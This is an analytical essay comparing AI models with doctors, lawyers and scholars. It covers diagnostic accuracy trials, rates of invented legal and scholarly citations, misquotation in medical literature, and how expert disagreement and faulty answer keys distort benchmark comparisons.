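For a clinic handling such questions, the most useful comparison is between the model and the specialist who would otherwise reply. The model could answer in a minute, while a specialist might take days. If the model's plans were nearly as good as the specialist's, a doctor could use the model while waiting for a reply, or instead of asking a specialist. Generalists' scores can't show whether the model is good enough for this, because the generalist had already decided not to answer alone. The results do suggest that a stuck generalist with no specialist to ask would benefit from consulting a leading model.

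### Results from working clinics

The Nairobi trial studied patients instead of prepared cases, and its AI tool only checked clinicians' notes. In the earlier, non-randomized study by Korom and colleagues, the same tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

In the randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues, reviewers gave better ratings to clinicians who had the tool, which is good evidence that the warnings changed what those clinicians wrote down. Some of that change may have been in the notes rather than the care. A tool that flags gaps in a record encourages clinicians to fill them, and reviewers may rate a fuller record more favorably.

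Treatment failures are less open to this problem, but they were too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit. If the tool cut them by 16%, as it did diagnostic errors in the earlier study, the rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. A trial would need around 28,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and this one had roughly 5,000.

A 2% failure rate also doesn't measure how often clinicians make mistakes. Some patients get worse after the right treatment, and many recover after the wrong one because their illness would have passed anyway. In a clinic that mostly sees coughs and mild infections, a tool could prevent many mistakes without visibly changing how many patients recover.

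| Study | Cases | Expert pool | Tools allowed | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO in *Science* (GPT-5) | 304 published cases and 325 emergency records | Generalists | Textbooks and internet for the published cases | One final diagnosis, graded by a model | 83% against 36% on published cases, 80% against 47% on emergency records |
| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency experiment (o1) | 76 emergency patients | Two internists | The same records as the model | Lists of diagnoses, graded by physicians | 67% against 55% and 50% at triage |
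| Wu and colleagues (leading models) | 100 questions referred to specialists | 101 generalists | Internet and reference works, with or without AI | Plans matched against specialists' ratings | Leading models ahead of physicians with and without AI |
| Agweyu and colleagues (AI checking clinicians' notes) | 9,691 clinic patients | 103 clinicians | Normal practice, with or without AI | Expert review and treatment failure | Better-rated care, no clear change in failures |

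The evidence in the table doesn't yet show that the advantage of AI fades as a test gets closer to real care. The Nairobi trial tested clinicians with an AI assistant, while the other studies tested models working alone. The models also differ in age and ability, and a newer one might have caught more of the Kenyan clinicians' mistakes. GPT-5's 34-point lead on emergency records may also not carry over to real care.

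Researchers in Boston have begun to test systems on patients. In October 2026, Beth Israel Deaconess reported a feasibility study in which 98 patients described their symptoms to Google's AMIE before a clinic visit, while a doctor supervised every conversation, according to 凤凰网. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. If the Microsoft study includes ordinary emergency patients, some will have nothing seriously wrong, so researchers could count false alarms as well as missed diagnoses.

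## Research and citation errors by lawyers and scholars

Researchers know much less about lawyers' mistakes than about doctors'. A wrong diagnosis may come to light when the patient comes back sicker, but a client can lose a lawsuit without anyone learning that a helpful precedent existed. No one seems to have measured lawyers' error rate by independently checking a random sample of ordinary legal work. The available evidence is mainly a survey of judges, records of malpractice claims and a short list of typing mistakes.

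### What judges and insurers notice

In 2018, the legal research company Casetext surveyed 66 federal and 43 state judges, as the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi reported. All of them said that they or their clerks had found case law that the attorneys should have cited but didn't. Over 27% said this happened most of the time or in almost every case, and fewer than 17% said it happened only rarely. Asked whether a missed precedent had ever affected the outcome of a motion or proceeding, 68% said it had.

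Casetext sold software for finding missed cases, and concluded that lawyers should use it. The 68% sounds alarming, but it covers everything a judge remembers. Suppose each judge has decided 3,000 motions, and a missed precedent changes the outcome of any one of them with probability *p*. Then

*1 − (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.68*

which gives a *p* of about 0.0004, or one motion in 2,600. If each judge had decided only 300 motions, it would be one in 260.

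The first question comes closer to measuring a rate, but "most of the time" could refer to briefs or to whole cases, which usually contain several briefs. Judges may also disagree about what a lawyer should have cited. Ambrogi mentions research by Susan Nevelow Mart, a law library director at the University of Colorado, who compared six legal research services and found hardly any overlap in their top ten results, so two careful lawyers with different subscriptions could easily miss different cases.

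Malpractice claims can't be used to calculate an error rate for lawyers or doctors. The American Bar Association periodically collects claims against lawyers from insurers and sorts them by field of law and type of mistake. But a client who sues over a lost case usually has to prove that a competent lawyer would have won it, which discourages claims about research errors that didn't affect the outcome. Research errors such as a missed precedent are also much harder to prove than a missed deadline.

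### Slips in briefs written before ChatGPT

The typing mistakes come from a Princeton study, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026). The researchers built a test for citation-checking software from excerpts of 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021. They planted errors in some excerpts and assumed the rest were correct. When a checker running on GPT-5 flagged passages they hadn't altered, they rechecked those passages and found 17 human slips.

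Seven of the slips were misspelled names, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. Five were misquotations, three gave the wrong volume number and two gave the wrong page. These 17 slips can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the researchers checked only what the software had flagged, and the software misses some errors. They had also chosen appeals briefs because they expected the citations to be good.

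Liu and colleagues couldn't find three more citations even on Westlaw, a large subscription database, though they weren't confident that the cases didn't exist. They also point to a 2009 case in Puerto Rico in which someone made up a citation. They say such inventions were rare before language models, which is plausible, but they don't give a rate.

Of the 27,949 distinct citations in the researchers' full collection of briefs, 2,854 were missing from CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Most of these used numbering from Westlaw or its competitor Lexis. Counting every missing citation as invented would therefore badly overstate the fabrication rate, putting it at about 10%.

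### Lawyers and software on the same questions

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) includes a concurrent human baseline. Six large law firms helped write 200 questions about US law, along with reference answers and the sources a good answer should cite. Vals AI later dropped one question because it contained an error.

A single US law firm supplied the lawyers, who were experienced in legal research. Vals AI doesn't say how many took part. They had two weeks to write their answers and could use any resource except generative AI. The software tested was three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT. The lawyers and the software got identically worded questions and couldn't ask follow-up questions, which a lawyer would normally do if a client's request was unclear.

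At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The lawyers scored 69% and the products scored between 74% and 78%.

The 69% doesn't mean that the lawyers got 31% of the questions wrong. An answer that reached the right conclusion but left out some minor information earned two of the three points for accuracy. If its sources were valid but weaker than those in the model answer, it also earned two of the three points for sources. With full marks for presentation, its score was

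*0.5 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.70*

Lawyers who wrote short, correct but slightly incomplete answers to every question would therefore score 70%, almost exactly what these lawyers scored. A product that answered three-quarters of the questions perfectly and gave useless answers to the rest would score 75%.

The real results differed in this direction, but were less extreme. The lawyers had fewer scores of zero than the products, and Vals AI thinks they lost points because they tended to write short, direct answers that didn't cover everything in the model answer. Some of the products' zeros came from failing to answer. Technical faults left seven questions blank, and on 18 other occasions a product reported that it couldn't find the right sources. Responses that didn't answer the question sometimes still earned points. On a question about campaign contribution limits, for which the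 lawyers got full marks, ChatGPT suggested that the user check official websites. The graders gave it half a point on average, for reasons that Vals AI couldn't explain.

The lawyers gave a short but poor answer to the question of whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits and trade associations. It generally doesn't, but there are exceptions for groups that serve their members' financial interests. The lawyers relied on a definition in the statute and one weak case, didn't explain the exceptions, and scored 18%, while the products scored 80% to 100%. A trade association that acted on the lawyers' answer could have got into trouble. On another question, the lawyers understood that "sponsor" and "broker" referred to the sale of securities and scored 100%, while some of the products misinterpreted the question as one about real estate.

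Vals AI also reports that the products' average beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions. It gives the average margin as 31 points where the products won and 9 points where the lawyers won. Those figures would put the products about 21 points ahead overall (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9). Their actual lead was between 5 and 9 points, so Vals AI must have calculated the margins in some other way or made a mistake.

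The choice of products could also make AI look better than it is. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and some that had signed up for legal research in an earlier round chose not to be in this study. If two more products had taken part and each scored 60%, the average for all six would be about 71%, not 76%, and the lead over the lawyers would nearly disappear. This selection makes the result a poor guide to legal software in general, though it doesn't affect the scores of the four products that stayed in. At least one of the four vendors is also a customer of Vals AI.

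The products date from July 2025, and current ones would presumably do better. The human baseline is also going out of date, because lawyers who work without AI may soon be hard to find. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

### How often models invent cases

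The best-known early test of legal research software comes from Stanford. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put about 200 questions, some deliberately based on false premises, to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They reported in *Hallucination-Free?* that the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support it, which means that many of the sources in those answers were real. No lawyers answered the same questions, and the software has changed a great deal since.

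The Princeton study used a narrower definition, calling a citation hallucinated if no such case existed or if the case name didn't match the volume and page number. Liu and colleagues asked eight models to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then checked more than 8,000 citations. All eight models had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025.

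| Model | Invented or mismatched citations |
|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 models | about 25% |
| Best GPT-4o model (2024) | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 6.57% |

The rise from 1.23% to 6.57% is too large to attribute to chance. The researchers reconstructed the prompts from court filings that already contained AI-invented citations, so the prompts probably include an unusually high share of requests that lead models to invent cases. The 6.57% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of cited cases that GPT-5.1 invents in everyday use.

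The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per citation or per document. The models produced about 11 citations per document on average. If errors were independent, 13% of documents with 11 citations would contain at least one bad citation at the lower rate, and 53% would at the higher rate. The percentage would probably be higher for GPT-5.1, because newer models tend to cite more cases per document. The rate per document may matter more to a lawyer, because judges punish people for filings.

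Nobody asked lawyers to draft documents from these prompts, so there is no human rate to compare with the 6.57%. The definition of a hallucination also covers some errors that a lawyer would call typos. One of the pre-2022 briefs cited volume 216 of a series of court reports instead of volume 276, which would have counted as a hallucination if GPT-5.1 had written it.

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested a wider range of models, 21 in all, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. Each model was given a legal problem taken from a real court opinion and asked to name, from memory, the cases that the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. For 20 of the models, the paper also reports a "misleading answer rate" of more than 94%, which is the share of low-scoring answers in which the model named a specific case instead of declining to answer. The named case could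 be a real one that the court had not cited, so the rate does not measure how often models invented cases.

Hardly any lawyer could recite volume and page numbers from memory either, but most would say they needed to look them up. When Chen and colleagues told the models they could decline to answer, the models made up fewer authorities but didn't get more right. Users also affect how often a model has the chance to invent a source. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) found that none of ten commercial models offered scholarly references unless the prompt asked for them.

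GPT-5.1 is a year old, and its rate may be a poor guide to current models, especially those that search a legal database before they answer. Liu and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, but only as a checker of other people's citations. The closest thing to evidence about newer models inventing citations is indirect and comes from the courts.

### Why court cases don't give a rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases in November 2026. He finds the cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags them.

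An invented citation gets into the database only if somebody notices it, a court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision.

*Recorded cases = affected filings × share noticed × share a court writes about × share the database finds*

Charlotin recorded 376 cases in the third quarter of 2026. If the three shares were 50%, 50% and 80%, there would have been about 1,900 affected filings, and if they were 10%, 30% and 80%, almost 16,000. Nobody knows the true shares, and they must vary from place to place. Charlotin's coverage is best in the United States, partly because American court records are easier to get. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) lists cases as "confirmed or suspected", so even the count of known cases is uncertain.

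A rate would also need a denominator, such as the number of filings drafted with AI, which courts don't generally record. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, since American courts alone receive a very large number of filings, but the database can't show whether he is.

The trend is hard to interpret too. Liu and colleagues wrote that affected filings were growing steadily, but their graph shows the cumulative total, which can never fall. New cases have since declined from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but users may also have become more careful, or judges may have tired of writing about the problem. The 117 cases recorded so far in the fourth quarter may exaggerate the drop, because they cover only about half the quarter and some decisions may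 reach the database late.

Even with a denominator, these cases would be a poor measure of lawyers' errors because, as Hicks notes, most involve people who represented themselves. Many of those people have no access to a commercial database where they could check a chatbot's answers.

### How often scholars misstate their sources

Scholarship has a much better human baseline. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies comparing claims in medical publications with their cited sources. The studies covered about 32,000 quotations from 1984 to 2022, almost all from before ChatGPT. A "quotation" here is any claim attributed to a source, whether verbatim or not.

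| Type of error | Share of quotations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% |
| Major: the source doesn't support the claim at all | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% |
| Minor: a small factual error or inconsistency | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% |
| Secondary: the source only repeats someone else's finding | 5.3% | 3.3–8.5% |

In one major error, authors claimed that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact short-term memory span, but the sources they cited did not mention the syndrome. A typical minor error was to write "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Secondary errors, such as citing a review article instead of the original study, are more debatable because the claim can still be true.

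The 16.9% is an average of very different results. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Some of this variation may come from the denominator, the number of quotations. In 22 of the studies, the original researchers had counted references but not quotations, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations by assuming 1.56 per reference. The error rate was 12.7% in these studies and 21.5% in the others.

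The reference standard is another reader's judgment about what the source supports. In the seven studies that measured agreement between readers, kappa averaged 0.73, which is higher than in many studies of misdiagnosis. The error rate has not fallen since the 1980s.

### Invented references in scientific papers

To count invented references, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Even before language models, a small share had no match because of formatting problems or obscure sources. This share was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. They treat the increase as the share that language models invented.

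| Collection | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% |
| Preprints in mathematics, physics and computing | 0.39% |
| Peer-reviewed biomedical articles | 0.27% |
| Preprints in biology | 0.21% |

They estimate that these collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025 alone. Most affected papers contained only a few among many real ones. When Zhao and colleagues traced biology preprints to their published journal versions, 85% of the unmatched references were still there.

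The 0.27% covers every reference in every paper, including papers whose authors never used a model. It is therefore not a model's error rate, and comparing it with the 8.0% of medical quotations with a major error doesn't show that humans are 30 times worse. Suppose a tenth of references came from models, 10% of those were invented, and authors caught three-quarters of the invented ones before publication. Then 0.25% of all references would be invented, although the models were wrong 10% of the time. In the experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they suggested, depending on the model and the task.

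The method also can't show how often people invented references before language models existed, because Zhao and colleagues subtract a background that includes any reference a scholar made up in 2021.

*Hallucination Detector* (2026), which describes a tool for checking references, cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers with about 97 million references. The audit found that one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 277 in early 2026. If each affected paper contained only one, about 0.01% of references would be fabricated in the latest period, a thirtieth of Zhao's 0.27%. The gap would be smaller if affected papers often had several. Both audits found a steep rise, but their estimates of its size differ too much for either to serve as a precise baseline.

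Smaller counts are even harder to use. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) mentions that the AI-detection company GPTZero found more than 100 invented citations in papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but this count is not an error rate.

### Do people misstate sources while models invent them?

People often say that humans misstate real sources and models make up imaginary ones. The evidence supports this only in part.

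| What is wrong with the citation | People without AI | Models, or people using them |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | Apparently rare, but nobody has a good rate | 1.23% to 6.57% of legal citations by recent models, including mismatched ones; 0.2% to 1.9% of references in papers |
| The source exists but the details are wrong | 17 slips in appeals briefs, with no rate | 24% of GPT-4's real references and 43% of GPT-3.5's |
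| The source doesn't support the claim | 8.0% of medical quotations | Some of the 17% to 33% of faulty answers in the Stanford study |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 come from an early experiment cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). They cover mistakes such as a wrong volume or page number in references to real papers, so models misstate real sources as well as inventing them. Inventing sources does seem to be far more typical of models than of people, though the evidence about people is mostly that hardly anyone complained about invented cases before 2023.

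Models' citation errors may become more like those of scholars if search tools eliminate most invented cases. A model that searches a database and cites only what it finds is very unlikely to invent a case, but it can still misread one.

A single rate can cover both kinds of error if it counts every citation that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. Suppose a lawyer makes 100 citations, invents none and seriously misstates eight, while a model makes 100, invents three and misstates five. Both have an error rate of 8%, but a client or judge would also want to know that only the model invented citations.

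Invented cases are usually easier to catch than misstatements, because a reader with a good database only has to look up the case, but can catch a misstatement only by reading the opinion. Software has the same difficulty. In the Princeton test, all but the weakest checker found more than 80% of the nonexistent and mismatched cases, but several found only about half of the planted misstatements. GPT-5 found 83% of the misstatements, but only 41% of all the passages it flagged contained an error. For Claude Opus 4.8, that figure was 76%, but it found only 63% of the errors.

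Misstating the holding of a real case can do more harm than citing an invented one, because it can persuade a judge to decide wrongly. An invented case may support a point of law that is correct, and the main damage is then wasted time and a fine. But an invented case is a strong sign that the author didn't check the source, which gives the reader a reason to distrust the other citations.

A fair comparison would report the two rates separately. Researchers could give lawyers and models the same assignments and have checkers open every source without knowing whether a lawyer or a model cited it. The checkers would record whether each source exists, whether the details are right and whether it supports the claim. Vals AI's graders did something similar, but its rubric combines these checks into a single score from 0 to 3. At 11 citations per document, 100 documents from each side would probably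 be enough to distinguish an invention rate of 1% from one of 3%, as long as errors didn't cluster in a few documents. The study should also include lawyers who use AI, since many now do.

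## When experts disagree about the correct answer

Careful people can read the same source and disagree about whether it supports a claim, and doctors can disagree about a diagnosis or treatment plan. Researchers then have to decide which answer counts as correct, and their choice affects the measured error rates of both people and models.

### Why disagreement is not an error rate

HealthBench tests how well language models answer health questions. For this test, 186 physicians judged whether models' responses met set criteria, usually with two physicians judging each item. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 items.

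If every item had exactly one right answer, at least one physician would be wrong in each split, and the average physician would be wrong at least 11% of the time. The true error rate could be well above 11%, because two physicians who agree can both be wrong. However, none of the disagreement would be error if both answers were defensible whenever the physicians split.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, some from vague instructions, and some from questions with more than one defensible answer. Researchers can partly separate these causes. A careless doctor will often give a different answer when shown the same case a month later. If the instructions were vague, clearer ones should reduce the disagreement. If doctors still disagree after reviewing the case again with clearer instructions, there may be no single right answer.

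In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of items when the conversation lacked information or contained ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the medical question itself was unsettled, the rate was almost the same, at 13.4%, perhaps because doctors agree that a good response should admit the uncertainty. Better-written questions would remove some disagreement, but Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing information and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation. Differences in how strict the physicians were also explained little.

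Physicians' inconsistency with their own judgments may explain much of the rest, but no physician graded the same item twice, so we can't tell how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Correcting for chance

Two doctors who guessed would still agree on some cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this.

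*Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Suppose two doctors read the same 100 chatbot answers and mark each one as harmful or harmless. A kappa of 1 would mean that they agreed on every answer, and a kappa of 0 would mean that they agreed no more often than expected by chance.

| | Doctor B: harmful | Doctor B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A: harmful** | 40 | 10 |
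| **Doctor A: harmless** | 10 | 40 |

Two doctors agree on 80 of 100 answers. Each calls half the answers harmful, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Now suppose harm is rare. Both doctors call the same two answers harmful, each calls four more harmful that the other calls harmless, and both call the remaining 90 harmless. Observed agreement rises to 92%. But each doctor now calls 94% of answers harmless, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, and kappa is only 0.29. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because the doctors agreed on only two of the ten answers that either of them called harmful.

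In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked physicians whether patients in written cases could look after themselves at home. The physicians agreed 91% of the time, but kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.67. About 84% of the cases had the same correct answer, so chance alone would have produced roughly 73% agreement.

The same problem can make a model look better than it is. Across three such questions, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B both matched the physicians' majority answer about 90% of the time, but a program that always gave the more common answer would have scored about 84% to 85%. The models' kappas were 0.52 and 0.69, respectively, and Llama did much worse on cases where the less common answer was correct.

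Even a high kappa doesn't mean that the answers are right. Two doctors who make exactly the same mistakes have a kappa of 1.

### How bad is the harm?

Comparing harm rates requires graders to agree on what counts as harm and how serious it is. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) collected 1,500 responses from individual models and panels of models to 100 written eye cases. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's o4-mini, graded every response against notes by expert ophthalmologists.

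| What the two AI judges assessed | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether the diagnosis was correct | 0.856 |
| Whether the response could cause harm | 0.599 |
| How severe the harm was | 0.369 |

On a widely used scale, 0.369 counts as only "fair" agreement. Doctors might agree more or less often than these AI judges did, so the figure can't be used to estimate doctors' agreement on severity. But it suggests that severity is much harder to grade consistently than diagnosis.

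The harm rate also depended on the judge. The leading commercial models gave potentially harmful responses in 22.5% of cases with Claude as the judge and 33.2% with o4-mini, although both judged the same responses. The comparison between systems changed less, with the panel of leading models having a harm rate 12.5 percentage points below its members' average with one judge and 14.3 points below with the other.

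Even an unreliable harm rate can be useful for ranking systems that the same judge graded. But if doctors' harm rate comes from one study and a model's from another, the difference may mostly reflect the judges. A unanimity rule like NOHARM's makes the count of severe errors more conservative, but it doesn't make judges from different studies agree.

In its basic form, kappa also counts a disagreement between "mild" and "severe" the same as one between "mild" and "moderate". Researchers can use a weighted version that gives partial credit for ratings that are close, or publish the full table of disagreements.

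### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key can contain mistakes even if nobody disputes it. For example, 5% of the answers in the key to a yes-or-no test might be wrong.

| Test-taker | Truly right | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 100% | 95% |
| Model whose errors are independent of the key's | 90% | 86% |
| Human who shares all of the key's mistakes | 90% | 95% |

The second model's score is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. The last term covers questions that the model and the key both get wrong. Their answers match on these because there are only two options. The human is right on 90% of questions and gets credit for another 5% by making the same mistakes as the key. The human therefore scores 0.95, the same as the perfect model and nine points higher than the second model, which is as accurate as the human. Something like this could happen if the doctors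 who wrote the key and those who took the test learned from the same outdated textbook.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for recovering the true accuracy.

*True accuracy = (score − a) / (s − a)*

Here *s* is the chance that the key marks a right answer as right, and *a* is the chance that it marks a wrong answer as right. For the second model, *s* is 0.95 and *a* is 0.05, so the formula gives (0.86 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 90%, which is the model's true accuracy.

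With the same values, the formula gives the human an accuracy of 100%. That is wrong because the key never marks down this human's right answers (*s* = 1) and accepts half of the wrong ones (*a* = 0.5). With those values of *s* and *a*, the formula gives 90% again. A researcher who knows only that the key is 95% correct can't make this correction because it requires knowing how often the test-taker and the key make the same mistakes.

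### Mistakes in well-known tests

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. Software flagged labels (the recorded answers) that looked wrong, and five online workers reviewed each one sent to them. If fewer than three supported the original label, it counted as an error. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the test sets and was about 6% for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The true rates may be higher, because nobody reviewed labels that the software hadn't flagged.

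Reviewers confirmed 2,916 label errors in ImageNet, but a majority agreed on one better label for only 1,428 of them. For 597 images, they thought both the original label and the proposed replacement were right. For the other 891, they rejected both labels or couldn't reach a majority.

Models can also learn labelers' mistakes. On the mislabeled images, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models, but matched the corrected labels less often. A model trained on doctors' records could likewise learn the doctors' habitual errors and get credit for them on a test the same doctors graded.

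Few people are qualified to check the answers to harder tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used set of very difficult questions in many subjects. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research company FutureHouse compared the chemistry and biology answers with published literature and found that about 29% were incorrect or misleading. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check it fully. The exam's makers later did their own check and found an error rate of 18%, so experts disagree even about how often the answer key is wrong.

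Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 as written, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, and some uncertain questions needed an expert the team didn't have, so the 1,832 questions in those two groups can't all be counted as having wrong answers. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revisions.

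The team works for Alibaba, which develops language models, and used models' answers to help find suspicious questions. This is a sensible way to save experts' time, but it is likely to find more mistakes that lower models' scores than mistakes that raise them.

### An audit of physics tests

This bias is clearer in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for which physicists audited six tests. For four of the tests, they reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. On the three that drew on public exercises and exams, 148 of the 152 apparent errors came from a faulty question, key or grader, and four came from the model. One automated grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

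The audit is strong evidence that the reported scores were too low. It doesn't show how often those four answer keys are wrong, because nobody reviewed the questions where the model and the key agreed. The model may have received credit for wrong answers on some of those questions.

| Test | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6 Sol's score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
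| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the percentages imply that the model got about 96 questions right before the audit and 91 afterwards. Its score rose because there were fewer questions, so the new score is only as reliable as the decisions about which ones to drop. The evidence from CMT-Benchmark is more convincing because the physicists repaired 29 questions and dropped only one, and the number the model got right rose from about 31 to 43.

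On CritPt, the model already scored 82.6% on 56 of the challenges before anyone repaired a question. The auditors had no access to the official answers and worked out their own, so most of the increase in score came from a different answer key and grader. They left out the other 14 challenges because they had too few people with the right expertise.

Auditors can also look for questions on which many models agree with one another but not with the answer key. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) searched 3,076 medical questions and flagged those that all twelve of their main models had missed and on which at least eight models chose the same answer. That pattern can point to a faulty key, but the models may also share a mistake, so an expert still has to check each flagged question.

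Correcting an answer key can turn a model's narrow loss to human experts into a win. Anyone who corrects a key should therefore also rescore the humans and review a random sample of the answers marked correct for each side.

### Doctors scored against their own votes

When no outside source gives the correct answer, researchers can use the judgment of an expert panel instead. Gourabathina and colleagues collected three physicians' answers to each case and treated the majority answer as correct. By that standard, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians scored 90.5%.

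This method is partly circular, because each physician's own answer helps decide what counts as correct. Suppose three doctors answer by flipping coins. Each will match the majority 75% of the time, because a doctor is outvoted only if both of the others get the opposite result. A fourth person who flips a coin but has no vote will match the majority 50% of the time.

The advantage is smaller for competent doctors but still large. Suppose three doctors and a model are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent.

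| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Doctor against a majority that includes the doctor's own vote | 84.0% |
| Model against the same majority | 73.8% |
| One doctor against another | 68.0% |

The doctor appears to beat the model by ten points even though they are equally accurate. GPT-4o's narrow lead over the physicians may therefore understate how well it did. But GPT-4o also had a small advantage because its answer to each question was the majority of three attempts, while each physician answered once.

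Researchers can reduce the circularity by leaving out the vote of the physician they are scoring. With three physicians, this leaves two, who may disagree. If researchers drop the cases where those two disagree and score the model against the same pairs, the doctor and the model in this example both get 76.5%. But this excludes 32% of the cases, which in practice are probably the harder ones. With a fourth physician, three votes always remain, so researchers can keep every case, and the doctor and the model both get 73.8%.

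Leaving out a physician's own vote doesn't correct for shared mistakes. If all four physicians learned the same wrong rule, the other three will still reward the fourth for following it and penalize a model that doesn't.

The table also helps explain a result in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). When GPT-4 checked whether sources supported medical statements, it agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other. A model exactly as good as each doctor would also agree with the consensus 73.8% of the time, while the doctors would agree with each other 68.0% of the time, because a majority makes fewer mistakes than one doctor. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 was the better judge. A fairer test would compare both the model and each doctor with the consensus of other doctors.

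### What the remedies cost

| Way of setting the key | Main cost | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudication, in which experts discuss or rule on disputed cases | Senior experts' time | Deference to a confident colleague, and mistakes nobody disputed |
| A panel vote | Several experts for every case | Defensible minority answers, and shared mistakes |
| Outcome data, such as biopsies or later diagnoses | Months or years of follow-up | Patients nobody followed up, and good decisions that turned out badly |
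| Keeping the spread of answers | Many experts for every case | Careless answers that look like legitimate opinions |

Adjudication works best when there is a right answer that somebody overlooked, as in many physics problems. It works less well when experts hold different but reasonable views about risk, because a ruling makes one of those views look like a mistake. Zhai and colleagues dealt with this by keeping a separate group for questions their experts couldn't resolve.

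Outcome data are the best way to settle whether a patient had cancer, but not whether a doctor was right to order a scan, since a sensible scan often finds nothing. Many of the mistakes people attribute to language models concern advice about decisions like this.

Borgohain and Mariathas argue for keeping the spread of answers, which distinguishes a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. Suppose six of ten doctors would operate on a patient and four would wait. If the majority answer counts as correct, a model that recommends surgery scores 100% and the doctors average 60%. If each answer instead earns credit equal to the share of doctors who chose it, the model scores 60% and the doctors average 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The model's lead falls from 40 points to eight. It still leads because it always picks the most popular answer, which doesn't require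 knowing more medicine than the doctors do.

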